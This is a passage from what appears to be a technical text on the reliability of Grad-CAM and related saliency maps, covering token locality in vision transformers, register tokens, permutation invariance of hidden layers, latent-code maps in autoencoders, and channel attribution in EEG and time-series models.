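The researchers ran the same test on DETR, the Detection Transformer, which finds and labels several objects in a picture. DETR first passes the picture through a ResNet-50, whose last feature map becomes the tokens of a transformer encoder. A picture of 640 × 480 pixels gives 20 × 15 tokens, one for every 32 × 32 pixels. A decoder follows, with object queries that have no place in the picture. When the researchers replaced some of DETR's tokens with noise, the whole reconstruction became slightly blurred and changed colour. Nobody could have told which tokens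 were noise, because the reconstruction network had filled the gaps with plausible content.

The other tokens may have held information about the missing places, or the reconstruction network may have filled in those places with plausible content, as photo-editing software does when it removes an object. To test these explanations, Rathjens and colleagues built a version in which the final step back to pixels could use only one token for each region. Noise inserted after the encoder was now visible, though less distinct than noise inserted just before the final step. Noise that had passed through the encoder blended almost completely into the picture. This suggests that DETR's encoder spreads the content of one place over several tokens, but the network that inverts the encoder also has attention and could still be filling in missing content. The evidence is also limited to two example pictures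 for each model, with no score.

If their reading is right, a Grad-CAM map on DETR's encoder tokens can mark a region whose content reached the output mainly through other tokens. The loss of correspondence probably starts before the transformer, because each token comes from a deep ResNet layer with the wide receptive fields described earlier. When Rathjens and colleagues trained DETR to classify pictures and removed the upper stages of its ResNet, the reconstructions kept more of the original shapes and colours. Changing the training data or the task made little difference. They did not repeat the noise test on these versions, so the experiment is evidence about lost detail more than about misplaced detail.

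Rathjens and colleagues also switched off all attention between the patches of ViT and retrained it briefly, so that only the class token collected information from them. The retrained network reached about 69% accuracy on ImageNet. Each of its patch tokens depends only on its own patch, so the token's gradient share is exactly 1. Perfect correspondence is therefore possible in a working classifier, though this one's accuracy was roughly 15 percentage points lower than that of the ViT-B/16 that Ghiasi and colleagues tested.

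### Tokens that store information about the whole picture

An average over all tokens can hide a few that behave differently. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such tokens in DINOv2, a family of networks trained on unlabelled pictures. In the largest version, about 2% of the patch tokens, which would be four or five on a grid of 196 patches, had norms roughly ten times as large as the rest. They appeared about a third of the way through the network's layers and about a third of the way through training, usually on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

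Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict different kinds of information from single tokens. The model for grid position predicted it correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but far better for recognising the subject of the picture. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with a high-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. The researchers conclude that the network finds patches that contain little information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole picture.

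Suppose our photograph has a patch of blank wall above the dog, and the network stores its summary of the picture in that patch's token. The dog score may depend heavily on that token, and Grad-CAM would then correctly give the token a high value. We make an error when we display that value over the wall as if it measured the wall's importance. Replacing the wall with another plain surface might not change the dog score, because the summary describes the dog.

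The choice of array affects how visible this is. Grad-CAM's score for a patch is proportional to the size of its token, so a token with ten times the usual norm can score far higher than all the others, and rescaling the map to its maximum then makes the dog nearly black. Layer normalisation removes the difference in size, so maps drawn on normalised tokens avoid this problem, but the token's content is still about the whole picture. Maps based on attention weights are affected differently, because the class token gives high-norm tokens a great deal of attention.

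Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that the position of these hot spots can be arbitrary. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, which learned to match pictures with captions, they found fewer than ten units in the MLP of layer 6 that were consistently very active at high-norm tokens. When they copied the activity of a small set of such units to a chosen patch and set it to zero elsewhere, the high norm and the class token's attention moved to that patch. They could also arrange the hot spots in the shape of a heart.

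They then moved the high norms from the image tokens to an extra token that started as all zeros. The attention maps lost their stray hot spots, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Switching the units off without giving the information another place to go lowered accuracy by about 20%. The network's accuracy depends on the stored information but not on where it is stored, so a hot spot where it is stored is not evidence about the image patch at that position.

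Darcet and colleagues had earlier proposed training networks with such spare tokens, which they call registers. This removed the high-norm patch tokens in all three kinds of network they trained, with little change in accuracy. Registers have since become common. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four by default, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to pass information between the images of a sequence. A register has no patch, so a heatmap has to leave it out, like the class token. The resulting map is cleaner, but it omits any influence that passes through the registers.

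Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) narrowed the original claims in a replication, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They found high-norm tokens in small networks as well as large ones, though not in the small version of DINOv2 (DINOv2-S). They also found stray hot spots in attention maps at tokens with ordinary norms, so checking the norms is not enough to rule them out. The table shows how well their linear models recovered a token's position and pixels. High-norm tokens in the table are the 2% with the highest norms in each network, even in DINOv2-S, where those norms are barely higher than the rest.

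| Network | Position right, ordinary tokens | Position right, high-norm tokens | Pixel error, ordinary tokens | Pixel error, high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% | 7.6% | 337 | 926 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 383 | 522 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 801 | 1,506 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 573 | 984 |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 3,945 | 3,687 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100.0% | 3,826 | 5,132 |

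In the four standard transformers, pixels are clearly harder to recover from high-norm tokens than from other tokens. Swin and PVT, which reduce the grid in stages as a convolutional network does, don't follow a common pattern. Baxevanakis and colleagues take PVT's perfect score to mean that its high-norm tokens encode position, but tokens that always occur at the same grid position would also score 100%.

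The low position scores of ordinary tokens in DeiT3 and OpenCLIP are less of a problem for heatmaps than they look, because a heatmap takes a token's position from its number in the list, and the token itself need not contain it. It matters more whether token 57, for example, depends on the pixels of patch 57, and the pixel test comes closer to measuring that.

### Tokens can become less local during training

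Registers don't prevent a slower loss of local content in tokens. *DINOv3* (2025) describes training a network with 6.7 billion parameters and four registers. The network's accuracy at classifying whole pictures rose throughout training, but its accuracy at labelling each part of a picture began to fall after about 200,000 steps and eventually dropped below its early level.

Similarity maps changed in a matching way. At 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth region around it. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were similar to it as well. The norms of the patch tokens stayed stable, so this was a different problem from high-norm tokens. The patch tokens had instead become more similar to the class token. A heatmap from the later network could therefore be less trustworthy than one from the earlier network, even if the architecture, layer and formula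 were the same and the later network classified images more accurately.

The remedy in *DINOv3*, called Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier copy of itself. If the rows of $X_S$ are the current network's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ are the earlier copy's, the added training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\rVert^2$$

Each product lists the similarity between every pair of patches. The loss pulls these similarities back to their earlier values but leaves the tokens free to change in other ways. The researchers applied the loss only after a million steps, yet accuracy at labelling parts of pictures improved within 10,000 steps of applying it. The loss restores relations between tokens, but it does not directly require any token to depend on its own pixels.

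In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied iBOT, a training objective used in DINOv2 and DINOv3. iBOT hides some patches from a network and trains it to predict what a second network computes for them. They trained transformers of four sizes on ImageNet with and without iBOT, keeping the other settings the same, and ran two tests on the tokens. The first measured how well a linear model could recover a patch's colours and textures from its token. The second cut a region out of a picture, enlarged it, and checked whether its tokens matched those from the same region of the full picture.

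In the two smaller sizes, iBOT made the matching substantially worse and left the recovery of colours and textures about the same. In the two larger sizes, it preserved or improved the matching but made colours and textures harder to recover from the deepest layers. Baxevanakis and colleagues credit iBOT for DINOv2's good scores in their table, and these results cast some doubt on that explanation. DINOv2 also differs from the other networks in the table in its data and the rest of its training, whereas Weng and colleagues changed only iBOT and its accompanying masking.

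Weng and colleagues call the result of their matching test "spatial correspondence", but a heatmap requires a slightly different property, which is that each token depends mostly on its own patch. A token can be easy to match because it combines its patch with the surroundings in a distinctive way. It would then pass the test even if it depended mostly on pixels outside its patch.

### Measuring the share in a given network

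How closely a token corresponds to its own patch varies with the training objective, the length of training, the layer and the architecture, so anyone who draws a heatmap on patch tokens has to measure the correspondence in the network they are using. None of these image studies reports a gradient share. Raghu and colleagues came closest, but their gradient images cover only the central token and are averaged over the input images.

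Calculating the share exactly takes 768 backward passes for each token in ViT-B/16, one for each of its numbers. An estimate is much cheaper. We draw a random list $v$ of 768 values, each +1 or −1, and differentiate the single number $v\cdot h_p$ back to the pixels. On average over many such lists,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert\frac{\partial (v\cdot h_p)}{\partial x_q}\Big\rVert^2=\Big\lVert\frac{\partial h_p}{\partial x_q}\Big\rVert^2$$

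One backward pass gives estimates for all 196 patches, and averaging a few dozen passes makes the estimates steadier. The tokens should come from the same array as the heatmap, such as the normalised tokens before attention in block 12. They should also come from the same photograph, because high-norm tokens appear at different places in different photographs.

The share of a token's own patch should then be compared with 0.5%, the value for a token that depends equally on every patch, and with the largest share of any other patch. If a token under a warm spot depends more on another patch than on its own, the heatmap shows that token's heat in the wrong place.

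## What does a map mean when hidden units have no place in the input?

A heatmap drawn directly on such units does not show places in the photograph. Its layout depends only on how the units are numbered, so renumbering them would change the picture without changing the network's outputs. Researchers usually get a meaningful map by going back to an earlier layer that still has a grid, but that map can locate things only as precisely as the earlier layer does.

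### Which axis has lost its link to the image?

The last convolutional layer of our classifier outputs an array of 196 positions by 64 feature channels. Grad-CAM sums over the channels, leaving one value for each position.

Several common kinds of layer have no axis that follows the image. They include fully connected layers, pooled vectors and the code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few latent variables and learns to rebuild the input from them. Transformers that gather information into a fixed set of learned vectors also have such layers. Examples are the Perceiver (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, *Perceiver*, 2021) and DETR, the object detector discussed earlier (Carion, Massa and colleagues, *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, 2020).

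| Hidden layer | Axes | Link to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | Units | No position axis; every unit draws on all positions |
| Pooled vector | Feature channels | Pooling has averaged out the position axis |
| Autoencoder code | Latent variables | No position axis |
| Perceiver latents | 512 latents × 1,024 embedding dimensions | No latent belongs to a pixel |
| DETR decoder output | 100 object queries × 256 embedding dimensions | No query belongs to a patch |
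| Learned query tokens in a vision-language model | Queries × embedding dimensions | No query belongs to a patch |

Grad-CAM's formula still works on a vector with no position axis, but it returns a single number. If we treat the units as the feature channels of a one-cell grid, with activations $v_k$, the whole map is

$$L=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_k}\,v_k\Big)$$

When a pooled vector feeds into a linear classifier without a bias, this number is the dog score, or zero if the score is negative.

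Arranging fully connected units in a grid does not give them places in the input. VGG's first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, so a program could arrange them in a 64 × 64 grid and stretch it over the photograph. The result would look more detailed than a 14 × 14 map, but unit 65 would sit directly below unit 1 only because the rows are 64 units long.

### Shuffling the hidden positions

Suppose we shuffle the positions of a hidden layer, so that position $p$ now holds the activations that position $\pi(p)$ held before:

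$$h'_{k,p}=h_{k,\pi(p)}$$

We also reorder the next layer's weights, so that each weight still multiplies the same activation as before. The network then gives the same score for every possible photograph. Its input gradients stay the same too, because the chain rule adds up the same terms in a different order. Even Grad-CAM's weights $\alpha_k$ stay the same, since an average does not depend on order. But the map becomes

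$$L'_p=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k\,h_{k,\pi(p)}\Big)=L_{\pi(p)}$$

which is the old map with its positions shuffled.

We can check this on a layer with two positions, with the cat on the left and the dog on the right. As in the earlier example, the floppy-ears channel has activations (0, 4) and the whiskers channel has (2, 0). This time the next layer is fully connected, with weights of (1, 2) for ears and (−1, 0) for whiskers, so the dog score is 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6. The average gradients are 1.5 for ears and −0.5 for whiskers, and the map before the ReLU is (−1, 6), which correctly puts the heat on the dog. If we swap the layer's two positions, along with their weights, the activations become (4, 0) and (0, 2) and the weights become (2, 1) and (0, −1). The score is still 6, but the map becomes (6, −1), which puts the heat on the cat.

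In a convolutional network, the weights before the layer show which arrangement of its positions is right. In that arrangement, each position takes input from a small window around the same place in the layer below. After a random shuffle, most positions would take input from windows somewhere else. These local weights are the only justification for laying the grid over the photograph, and Grad-CAM's formula includes no check that the weights are local.

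A fully connected layer gives no such evidence, because every unit draws on all positions and any numbering of the units fits the weights equally well. Training doesn't favour any numbering either, because the initial weights are drawn independently at random from the same distribution and the usual training rules treat all units alike. A layer of 32 latent variables therefore has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, equally likely orders.

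In a standard vision transformer, we could shuffle the patch tokens between blocks 6 and 7 and get the same dog score without undoing the shuffle or changing any weights. Each block applies the same weights to every token, and attention sums over the tokens regardless of their order. The heatmap, however, would be shuffled. Drawing token 57's value over patch 57 makes sense only to the extent that the residual connections have kept that patch's content in the token.

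### Should equivalent networks get the same map?

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* argued against CAM using implementation invariance, an axiom that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The axiom requires an attribution method to give identical attributions to any two networks whose outputs agree for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a network may have more parameters than its function needs, so training can reach different parameter settings that compute the same function, and the attributions should not depend on which one it reaches.

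Input gradients satisfy the axiom because the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel depends only on the function. The chain rule gives the same derivative whatever hidden layers compute that function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass finite differences from layer to layer instead of derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues show that they violate the axiom, because the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, among the methods that satisfy it.

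The axiom concerns attributions to input features, so it does not apply directly to Grad-CAM's scores for hidden positions. It applies once we stretch those scores over the photograph and treat them as pixel scores, and the swapped network shows that Grad-CAM then violates it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes a similar failure in a method that uses a network's first layer to detect interactions between input features. Two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, so the method's results may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure.

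Someone who wants to know how a network works, and not just what it computes, could reject the axiom. Two networks can reach the same answers by different steps, and an account of those steps should differ between them. But this doesn't justify the difference between our two maps, because the swapped network performs the same steps as the original, with the same units and connections, and only the numbering has changed. If we traced each unit's heat back to the pixels the unit depends on, both networks would have the same map.

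### Mixing the feature channels

Grad-CAM's map depends on the order of the positions but, as we saw with embedding dimensions, not on how the network divides information among its feature channels. To see why, suppose we replace the channels at every position with new combinations of them, using the same invertible matrix $M$ across the whole grid, and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights. If $h_p$ is the list of activations at position $p$ and $\alpha$ is the list of Grad-CAM's weights, then

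$$\tilde h_p=Mh_p,\qquad \tilde\alpha=(M^{-1})^{\top}\alpha,\qquad \tilde\alpha^{\top}\tilde h_p=\alpha^{\top}M^{-1}Mh_p=\alpha^{\top}h_p$$

The weights transform by the inverse of the matrix, so the mixing cancels and the map stays the same. (The mixing has to come after the layer's own ReLU, because a ReLU on the mixed channels would give different results.)

In the two-position example, the new channels could be the sum and difference of the ears and whiskers channels. Their activations at the left and right positions are (2, 4) and (−2, 4), and their average gradients are 0.5 and 1. The left position gets 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −1 and the right gets 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 6. The map is the same as before, even though the sum channel responds to both a dog's ears and a cat's whiskers.

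The claim by Wall and colleagues that Grad-CAM assumes channels with "independently meaningful visual patterns" is therefore wrong about the map, but it is right for anyone who interprets the weights one by one. In the original network the whiskers channel has a negative weight, which we could interpret as evidence against a dog, but after the mixing both weights are positive. The claim also holds for some of Grad-CAM's relatives. Ablation-CAM, which weights each channel by how much the score falls when we remove that channel, depends on where one channel ends and the next begins. The table gives the maps before the ReLU:

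| Method | Original | Positions swapped | Channels mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (−1, 6) | (6, −1) | (−1, 6) |
| HiResCAM | (−2, 8) | (8, −2) | (−2, 8) |
| Ablation-CAM | (−4, 32) | (32, −4) | (4, 24) |

Mixing the channels makes Ablation-CAM's map highlight the cat somewhat, even though the network still computes the same function. HiResCAM is as sensitive to the swap as Grad-CAM, because its guarantee covers only how much each hidden position adds to the score.

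In a fully connected layer, one matrix can mix all the units with each other. The only combination of gradients and activations that every such mixing leaves unchanged is the sum of their products, $\sum_k(\partial y/\partial v_k)\,v_k$, which is the one-cell map we started with.

### Learned queries

In attention, a query is the vector that determines what a token collects from other tokens. A ViT computes a query from each patch token. The Perceiver and DETR instead learn a fixed set of vectors during training and use them to collect information from the image, so none of these vectors starts out representing a patch.

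The Perceiver collects information from all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, each tagged with its position, into 512 latents. We could arrange the latents in a 16 × 32 grid and draw a heatmap on it, but reordering their starting vectors would rearrange the heatmap without changing the network's answers.

Jaegle and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of every ImageNet picture in the same way, after attaching the position tags, so that the order of the pixels carried no information. The Perceiver's accuracy stayed at 78.0%, while a ViT with the same tags fell from 76.7% to 61.7% and a ResNet-50 fell from 73.5% to 39.4%. This shows how heavily the ResNet relies on neighbouring pixels being next to each other in its input, and the same local processing gives its hidden grid a meaning. The experiment doesn't test the permutation argument, because it shuffled the input and not a hidden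 layer.

Each of the Perceiver's cross-attention layers has a table of attention weights with a row for every latent and a column for every pixel. Each column corresponds to exactly one pixel because the network computes each key and value from a single pixel. We can therefore draw a map for a latent by plotting its row. In an example by Jaegle and colleagues, a dog was clearly visible in several maps from the first cross-attention layer, while later layers gave plaid patterns that seem to come at least partly from the position tags. Such a map shows where a latent collected information, but not whether that information affected the class score.

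A later version, *Perceiver IO* (2021), adds a second set of queries that collect information from the latents to produce an output of any shape. With one query per pixel, the output is a grid whose positions match the photograph's by index. But each output vector can contain information from anywhere in the photograph, because the latents can.

DETR's decoder has 100 object queries, each of which predicts either one object and its box or "no object". Training matches the predictions to the real objects before computing the error, so the order of the queries doesn't affect it. Grad-CAM on the decoder's output would give 100 scores, which could be arranged row by row in a 10 × 10 grid. If query 17 predicted our dog, its score would appear in the second row and seventh column, wherever the dog was in the image.

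The queries are still loosely connected with place. Carion and colleagues plotted the boxes that 20 of the queries predicted across the validation pictures of COCO, a standard dataset for object detection. Each query favoured several combinations of area and box size, and almost all of them also predicted boxes that spanned the picture. The plots show where a query's boxes tend to lie over many pictures, but they don't show which pixels the query depends on in a given picture.

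The decoder's attention weights are more useful for that, because they have a column for each position on the encoder's grid. Carion and colleagues found that queries mostly attended to the extremities of an object, such as its head and legs. They suggest that the encoder has already separated the objects, so the decoder needs only the extremities to predict the class and the box. If so, the encoder's token at a dog's paw may hold information about the whole animal, and heat there doesn't mean DETR recognised the dog by its paw.

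DETR's vectors can also contain information about place that their numbering does not show. This is plausible because DETR computes the coordinates of every box from these vectors. When Rathjens and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the decoder's output, the results contained recognisable structure from the objects in each photograph, although their average squared error was larger than that of guessing the dataset's average picture every time.

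Carion and colleagues also trained a version of DETR without spatial position vectors, so its transformer received the image features as an unordered set. This version's detection score was 32.8, compared with 40.6 for the version with the vectors. It could still place boxes, presumably because the features contain information about their position in the image.

Some vision-language models use learned queries to condense an image before passing it to a language model. The vectors these queries produce have no image layout, for the same reason that the vectors for text tokens in cross-attention have none.

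### Maps for latent codes

To draw maps for latent codes, researchers go back to a layer with a grid. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, did this for a type of autoencoder whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent variable and then draws the code at random from those distributions. They treat one latent variable $z_i$ as if it were a class score and differentiate it back to a convolutional layer of the encoder:

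$$\alpha_k^{(i)}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_{k,p}},\qquad M_p^{(i)}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k^{(i)}h_{k,p}\Big)$$

A code of 32 latent variables gives 32 maps. In each map, the latent variable $z_i$ determines only the weights $\alpha_k^{(i)}$. The map's spatial correspondence to the input comes from the convolutional layer, so high values over the dog do not mean that $z_i$ corresponds to that part of the image.

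Liu and colleagues used the method to find anomalies. They trained an autoencoder only on normal pictures, added up the means of all the latent variables for a new picture, and drew a map for this sum. On videos of a pedestrian walkway, where the anomalies included cars and bicycles, they measured how well the maps ranked anomalous pixels above normal ones. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The maps scored 0.89, 0.92 and 0.91 when drawn on grids of 50 × 50, 25 × 25 and 12 × 12 positions, so the result depends to some extent on which layer supplies the grid. The usual approach of comparing the picture with its reconstruction scored 0.86. Liu and colleagues did not report maps of the same layers with random weights, so we can't tell how much of the success comes from the latent code rather than the convolutional features.

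The sum is a questionable target because it depends on the signs of the latent variables, which are arbitrary. If we flip the sign of one latent variable and undo the flip in the decoder's weights, we get an equally good autoencoder with the same reconstructions. Suppose that two latent variables have maps of (3, 0) and (0, −2) before the ReLU. The map of their sum is (3, −2), which the ReLU turns into (3, 0). If we flip the second variable, the map becomes (3, 2), so the second place is now highlighted when it was blank before. With 32 latent variables, there are more than four billion equivalent autoencoders that differ only in their signs. The squared length of the mean vector would be a safer target, because it does not depend on signs.

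Training can push latent variables to depend on separate places in the input. Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pictures of simple shapes, with a penalty for overlap between the maps of two latent variables. With this penalty, a standard score for how well the latent variables separate the pictures' underlying properties rose from about 0.82 to 0.90. However, latent variables can represent separate properties even if their maps overlap, since the size and angle of a shape depend on the same pixels.

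*Attri-VAE* (2022) applies the method to medical images and trains particular latent variables to follow chosen attributes. This makes it clearer what each map is about, but the positions in the map still come from the encoder's last convolutional layer.

Omae (2025), in *PCA- and SVM-Grad-CAM for Convolutional Neural Networks*, does the same for principal components, which are the directions in which a layer's activations vary most over a dataset. He used VGG-16 with new fully connected layers and reduced the 30 units of the second one to three components. With $h_k$ for the 36 activations of feature channel $k$ on a 6 × 6 grid, the derivative of the components $c$ is

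$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial h_k}=V^{\top}D_2W_2D_1W_{1,k}$$

From right to left, $W_{1,k}$ holds the weights from the 36 positions to the 40 units of the first fully connected layer, and $W_2$ holds the weights from those units to the next 30. $D_1$ and $D_2$ set the derivative to zero for units whose ReLU is inactive, and $V^{\top}$ combines the 30 units into three components. Only the columns of $W_{1,k}$ correspond to positions, and PCA-Grad-CAM adds these columns up to get one weight per feature channel, so the layout of the finished map comes entirely from the convolutional activations.

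Ordinary Grad-CAM can be applied to such a layer, although Omae says it cannot. It needs only a differentiable number to start from, and a principal component is one, as were Liu and colleagues' latent variables. Omae's contribution is the explicit formula and a pair of maps for each component, one for the regions that raise it and one for those that lower it. The pair also deals with the sign problem, because if a program returns a component with its sign reversed, the two maps simply swap.

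In a classifier for dogs and cats, the two maps of the first component marked cats' faces and dogs' faces. In a different classifier, the first component's negative map was strong on the sky in pictures of airplanes. Omae judged these maps by eye, so we don't know whether replacing the sky would raise that component.

The borrowed grid is also very coarse. His pictures measured 200 × 200 pixels, and the earlier formula gives a unit after VGG-16's fifth pooling layer a receptive field 212 pixels wide. A cell near the middle of the 6 × 6 grid can therefore respond to almost the whole picture.

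In an encoder made only of fully connected layers, the hidden units have no spatial layout that matches the input, so a map has to score the input directly. It can do this by computing the gradient of the output with respect to the input, or by changing parts of the input and measuring how the output responds.

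## What do gradients show when an encoder mixes its input channels into latent variables?

The gradient of a network's final output shows how the output responds to each input channel, even when the layers in between have mixed the channels thoroughly. It doesn't show which channels contain the signal, because a channel of pure noise can have a large gradient. The gradient of a single latent variable is even harder to interpret, because many training methods don't prevent the latent variables from mixing with one another.

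These problems matter most for brain recordings and other multivariate time series. In electroencephalography (EEG), each input channel is an electrode on the scalp, and researchers usually want to know which electrodes mattered. Our photograph classifier also adds up its input channels in the first layer, but few people want to know whether the red or the green values led it to label a picture a dog.

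### A time axis without an electrode axis

Suppose that a network receives EEG from 64 electrodes over 3,000 time steps and decides which of two movements a person is imagining. A common kind of first layer slides its kernels along the time axis and adds up all the electrodes as it goes:

$$h_{k,t}=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{d}w_{k,c,d}\;x_{c,t+d}\Big)$$

Here $c$ runs over the electrodes and $d$ over the time steps in the window. The result is indexed by time but not by electrode, so Grad-CAM returns 3,000 scores, one per time step. A program can copy the scores across 64 rows to match the shape of the recording, but the rows will be identical.

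You can't tell from an activation alone which electrode the signal came from either. If a feature channel gives two electrodes a weight of 1 each, readings of 3 and 0 produce the same activation as readings of 0 and 3. Several feature channels with different weights can distinguish these two cases, but Grad-CAM adds the feature channels together.

### How XCM keeps the variables apart

Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *XCM*, designed a convolutional network so that Grad-CAM could mark both moments and variables. For a series with $T$ time steps and $D$ variables, the network has two branches that both start from the raw input:

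1. The first branch uses two-dimensional convolutions whose kernels cover a window of time but only one variable. Each of its feature channels is a grid of $T\times D$ positions.
2. The second branch uses kernels that cover the same window and all the variables, so each feature channel has $T$ positions.

The network reduces each branch to one feature channel, joins the two into an array of $T\times(D+1)$, applies another convolution along time, and ends with global average pooling and a classifier. Grad-CAM on the first convolution of the first branch gives a map over time and variables, while the same calculation in the second branch gives a map over time alone. The convolutions pad their inputs, so both maps are as long as the series and need no stretching along time.

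In the first branch, a unit's receptive field contains only its own variable, so hidden positions correspond exactly to variables. The correspondence over time can be much looser. Fauvel and colleagues chose the window width by cross-validation on 30 public datasets, and for half of them the best window covered at least 80% of the series. With a window that wide, heat at one moment could come from almost any other moment.

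The variable map also has two weaknesses that come from Grad-CAM. It covers only influence that passes through the first branch, so it misses any that passes through the second, which combines variables. Grad-CAM's averaging also runs over the variables here, which discards the later convolution's separate weights for each variable.

A synthetic test suggests that this matters. Fauvel and colleagues made 20 series with two variables and 100 time steps. All were sine waves, except that half had a square signal on the first variable between steps 60 and 80. XCM classified the ten test series correctly. In the example they show, its time map was high from step 63 to step 76, an overlap of 0.65 with the true window. An earlier network, MTEX-CNN, scored 0.40, which they attribute to the stretching its maps need. But XCM's variable map also had regular patches of heat on the second variable, which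 was the same in both classes. Fauvel and colleagues dismiss these patches as irrelevant because they are uniformly high or low. The overlap score does not count them, since 0.65 is the 13 correct steps out of 20 on the first variable.

The patches may well be the same error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in their masked network. The same kernels run over both variables, so a feature channel that responds to the sine wave's peaks gets the same weight for both variables. Fauvel and colleagues rate the faithfulness of XCM's explanations as perfect, but they rely on the randomisation tests that, as we saw, don't detect this error.

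### Saliency methods find the moment more easily than the variable

Input gradients don't need a special architecture, because the chain rule passes through the first layer's weights, and these have an electrode index. If $g_{k,t}$ is the derivative of the score with respect to feature channel $k$'s weighted sum at time $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{c,t}}=\sum_k\sum_d w_{k,c,d}\;g_{k,t-d}$$

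This gives a separate value for each electrode at each moment. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested how well such values identify the right variables at the right times in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They built 70 datasets, generating each of ten kinds with seven different random processes. Most contained series of 50 variables over 50 time steps, with a constant added to a known block of entries for one class and subtracted for the other. They trained four kinds of network: two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network whose kernels slide along time, and a transformer. They applied ten saliency methods and a random control to these networks.

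The maps were poor even when the networks were more than 95% accurate. The methods often found the informative time steps but marked nearly all the variables at those steps, so they missed few informative variables but included many uninformative ones. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of saliency method, and in many cases the maps were little better than random.

The random processes generated each variable independently, so a network could not use noise in the uninformative variables to cancel noise elsewhere. Some of the saliency on the uninformative variables could still be faithful, because a trained network may give weight to variables that don't help it. Ismail and colleagues also point out that a network need not use every informative variable, so a low recall score is ambiguous.

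They attribute the failure mainly to the conflation of time and variables in the maps. When they fed the same data to an ordinary image network as if it were a picture, the maps distinguished the informative variables from the others. The maps were also clear when they rearranged the data into one long single-variable series. They don't recommend doing this in general because it often makes the network less accurate. They do not establish the mathematical mechanism.

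Part of the mechanism may be visible in the chain rule. If the first layer has one feature channel and a window one step wide, the gradient is simply

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{c,t}}=w_c\,g_t$$

The ranking of variables is then the same at every moment, and an important moment raises the scores of all the variables with sizeable weights. With more feature channels, the gradient is a sum of such products, so the ranking can change over time. Whether it changes much in a trained network has to be tested.

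Ismail and colleagues' remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any saliency method. It sets all the variables at one time step to zero, recomputes the map, and adds up the absolute changes in the map to get a score for that step. For the steps that score above a threshold, it does the same with one variable at a time. The final value for a variable at a given step is the product of the two scores. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for the temporal convolutional network, where higher is better. The informative block stays in the middle in one dataset and moves from series to series in the other:

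| Method | Block in the middle | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Input gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

The maps improve but are still far from accurate, and they take a lot of computation. Producing one map for a series of 50 variables and 50 time steps can require computing more than 2,500 others.

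The published algorithm is also ambiguous. It is described as masking variable $i$ at time $t$, but its formula masks variable $i$ at every time step. If we follow the formula, a variable has the same score at all times, and the map is again a single product of a time score and a variable score. Suppose variable 1 matters only at step 1 and variable 2 only at step 2. Both steps and both variables get a score of 1, so all four entries of the map are equal. Masking one variable at one time step avoids this.

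*Time to Focus* (2022) measured how much attributions jump from one time step to the next and found that gradient-based methods were the least continuous. It gives noisy gradients as one cause. A smooth map is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. TimeX, TimeX++ and ExtremalMask learn a mask or a simpler surrogate network for time series, but *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that all three assume dense, regularly sampled data. Hospital records are often sparse and irregular.

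### A channel without signal can have a large gradient

Even a perfect input gradient can mislead people about where a signal comes from. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain the problem for linear decoders in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Two electrodes are enough to show it. Electrode 1 picks up a brain signal $s$ plus some noise $n$, perhaps from a muscle, and electrode 2 picks up only the noise:

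$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

The best decoder subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$, because $x_1-x_2=s$. Its weights, or filter, are $w=(1,-1)$, and since the decoder is linear, these are also its input gradient. A saliency map of absolute values gives both electrodes the same value, although electrode 2 contains no signal.

Like the watermark in the earlier example, electrode 2 is a suppressor. A map that marks it is faithful, because raising its reading by 1 lowers the output by 1. Electrode 2 also makes the decoder much more accurate. If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, electrode 1 alone explains only 20% of the signal's variance, while the two electrodes together recover the signal exactly.

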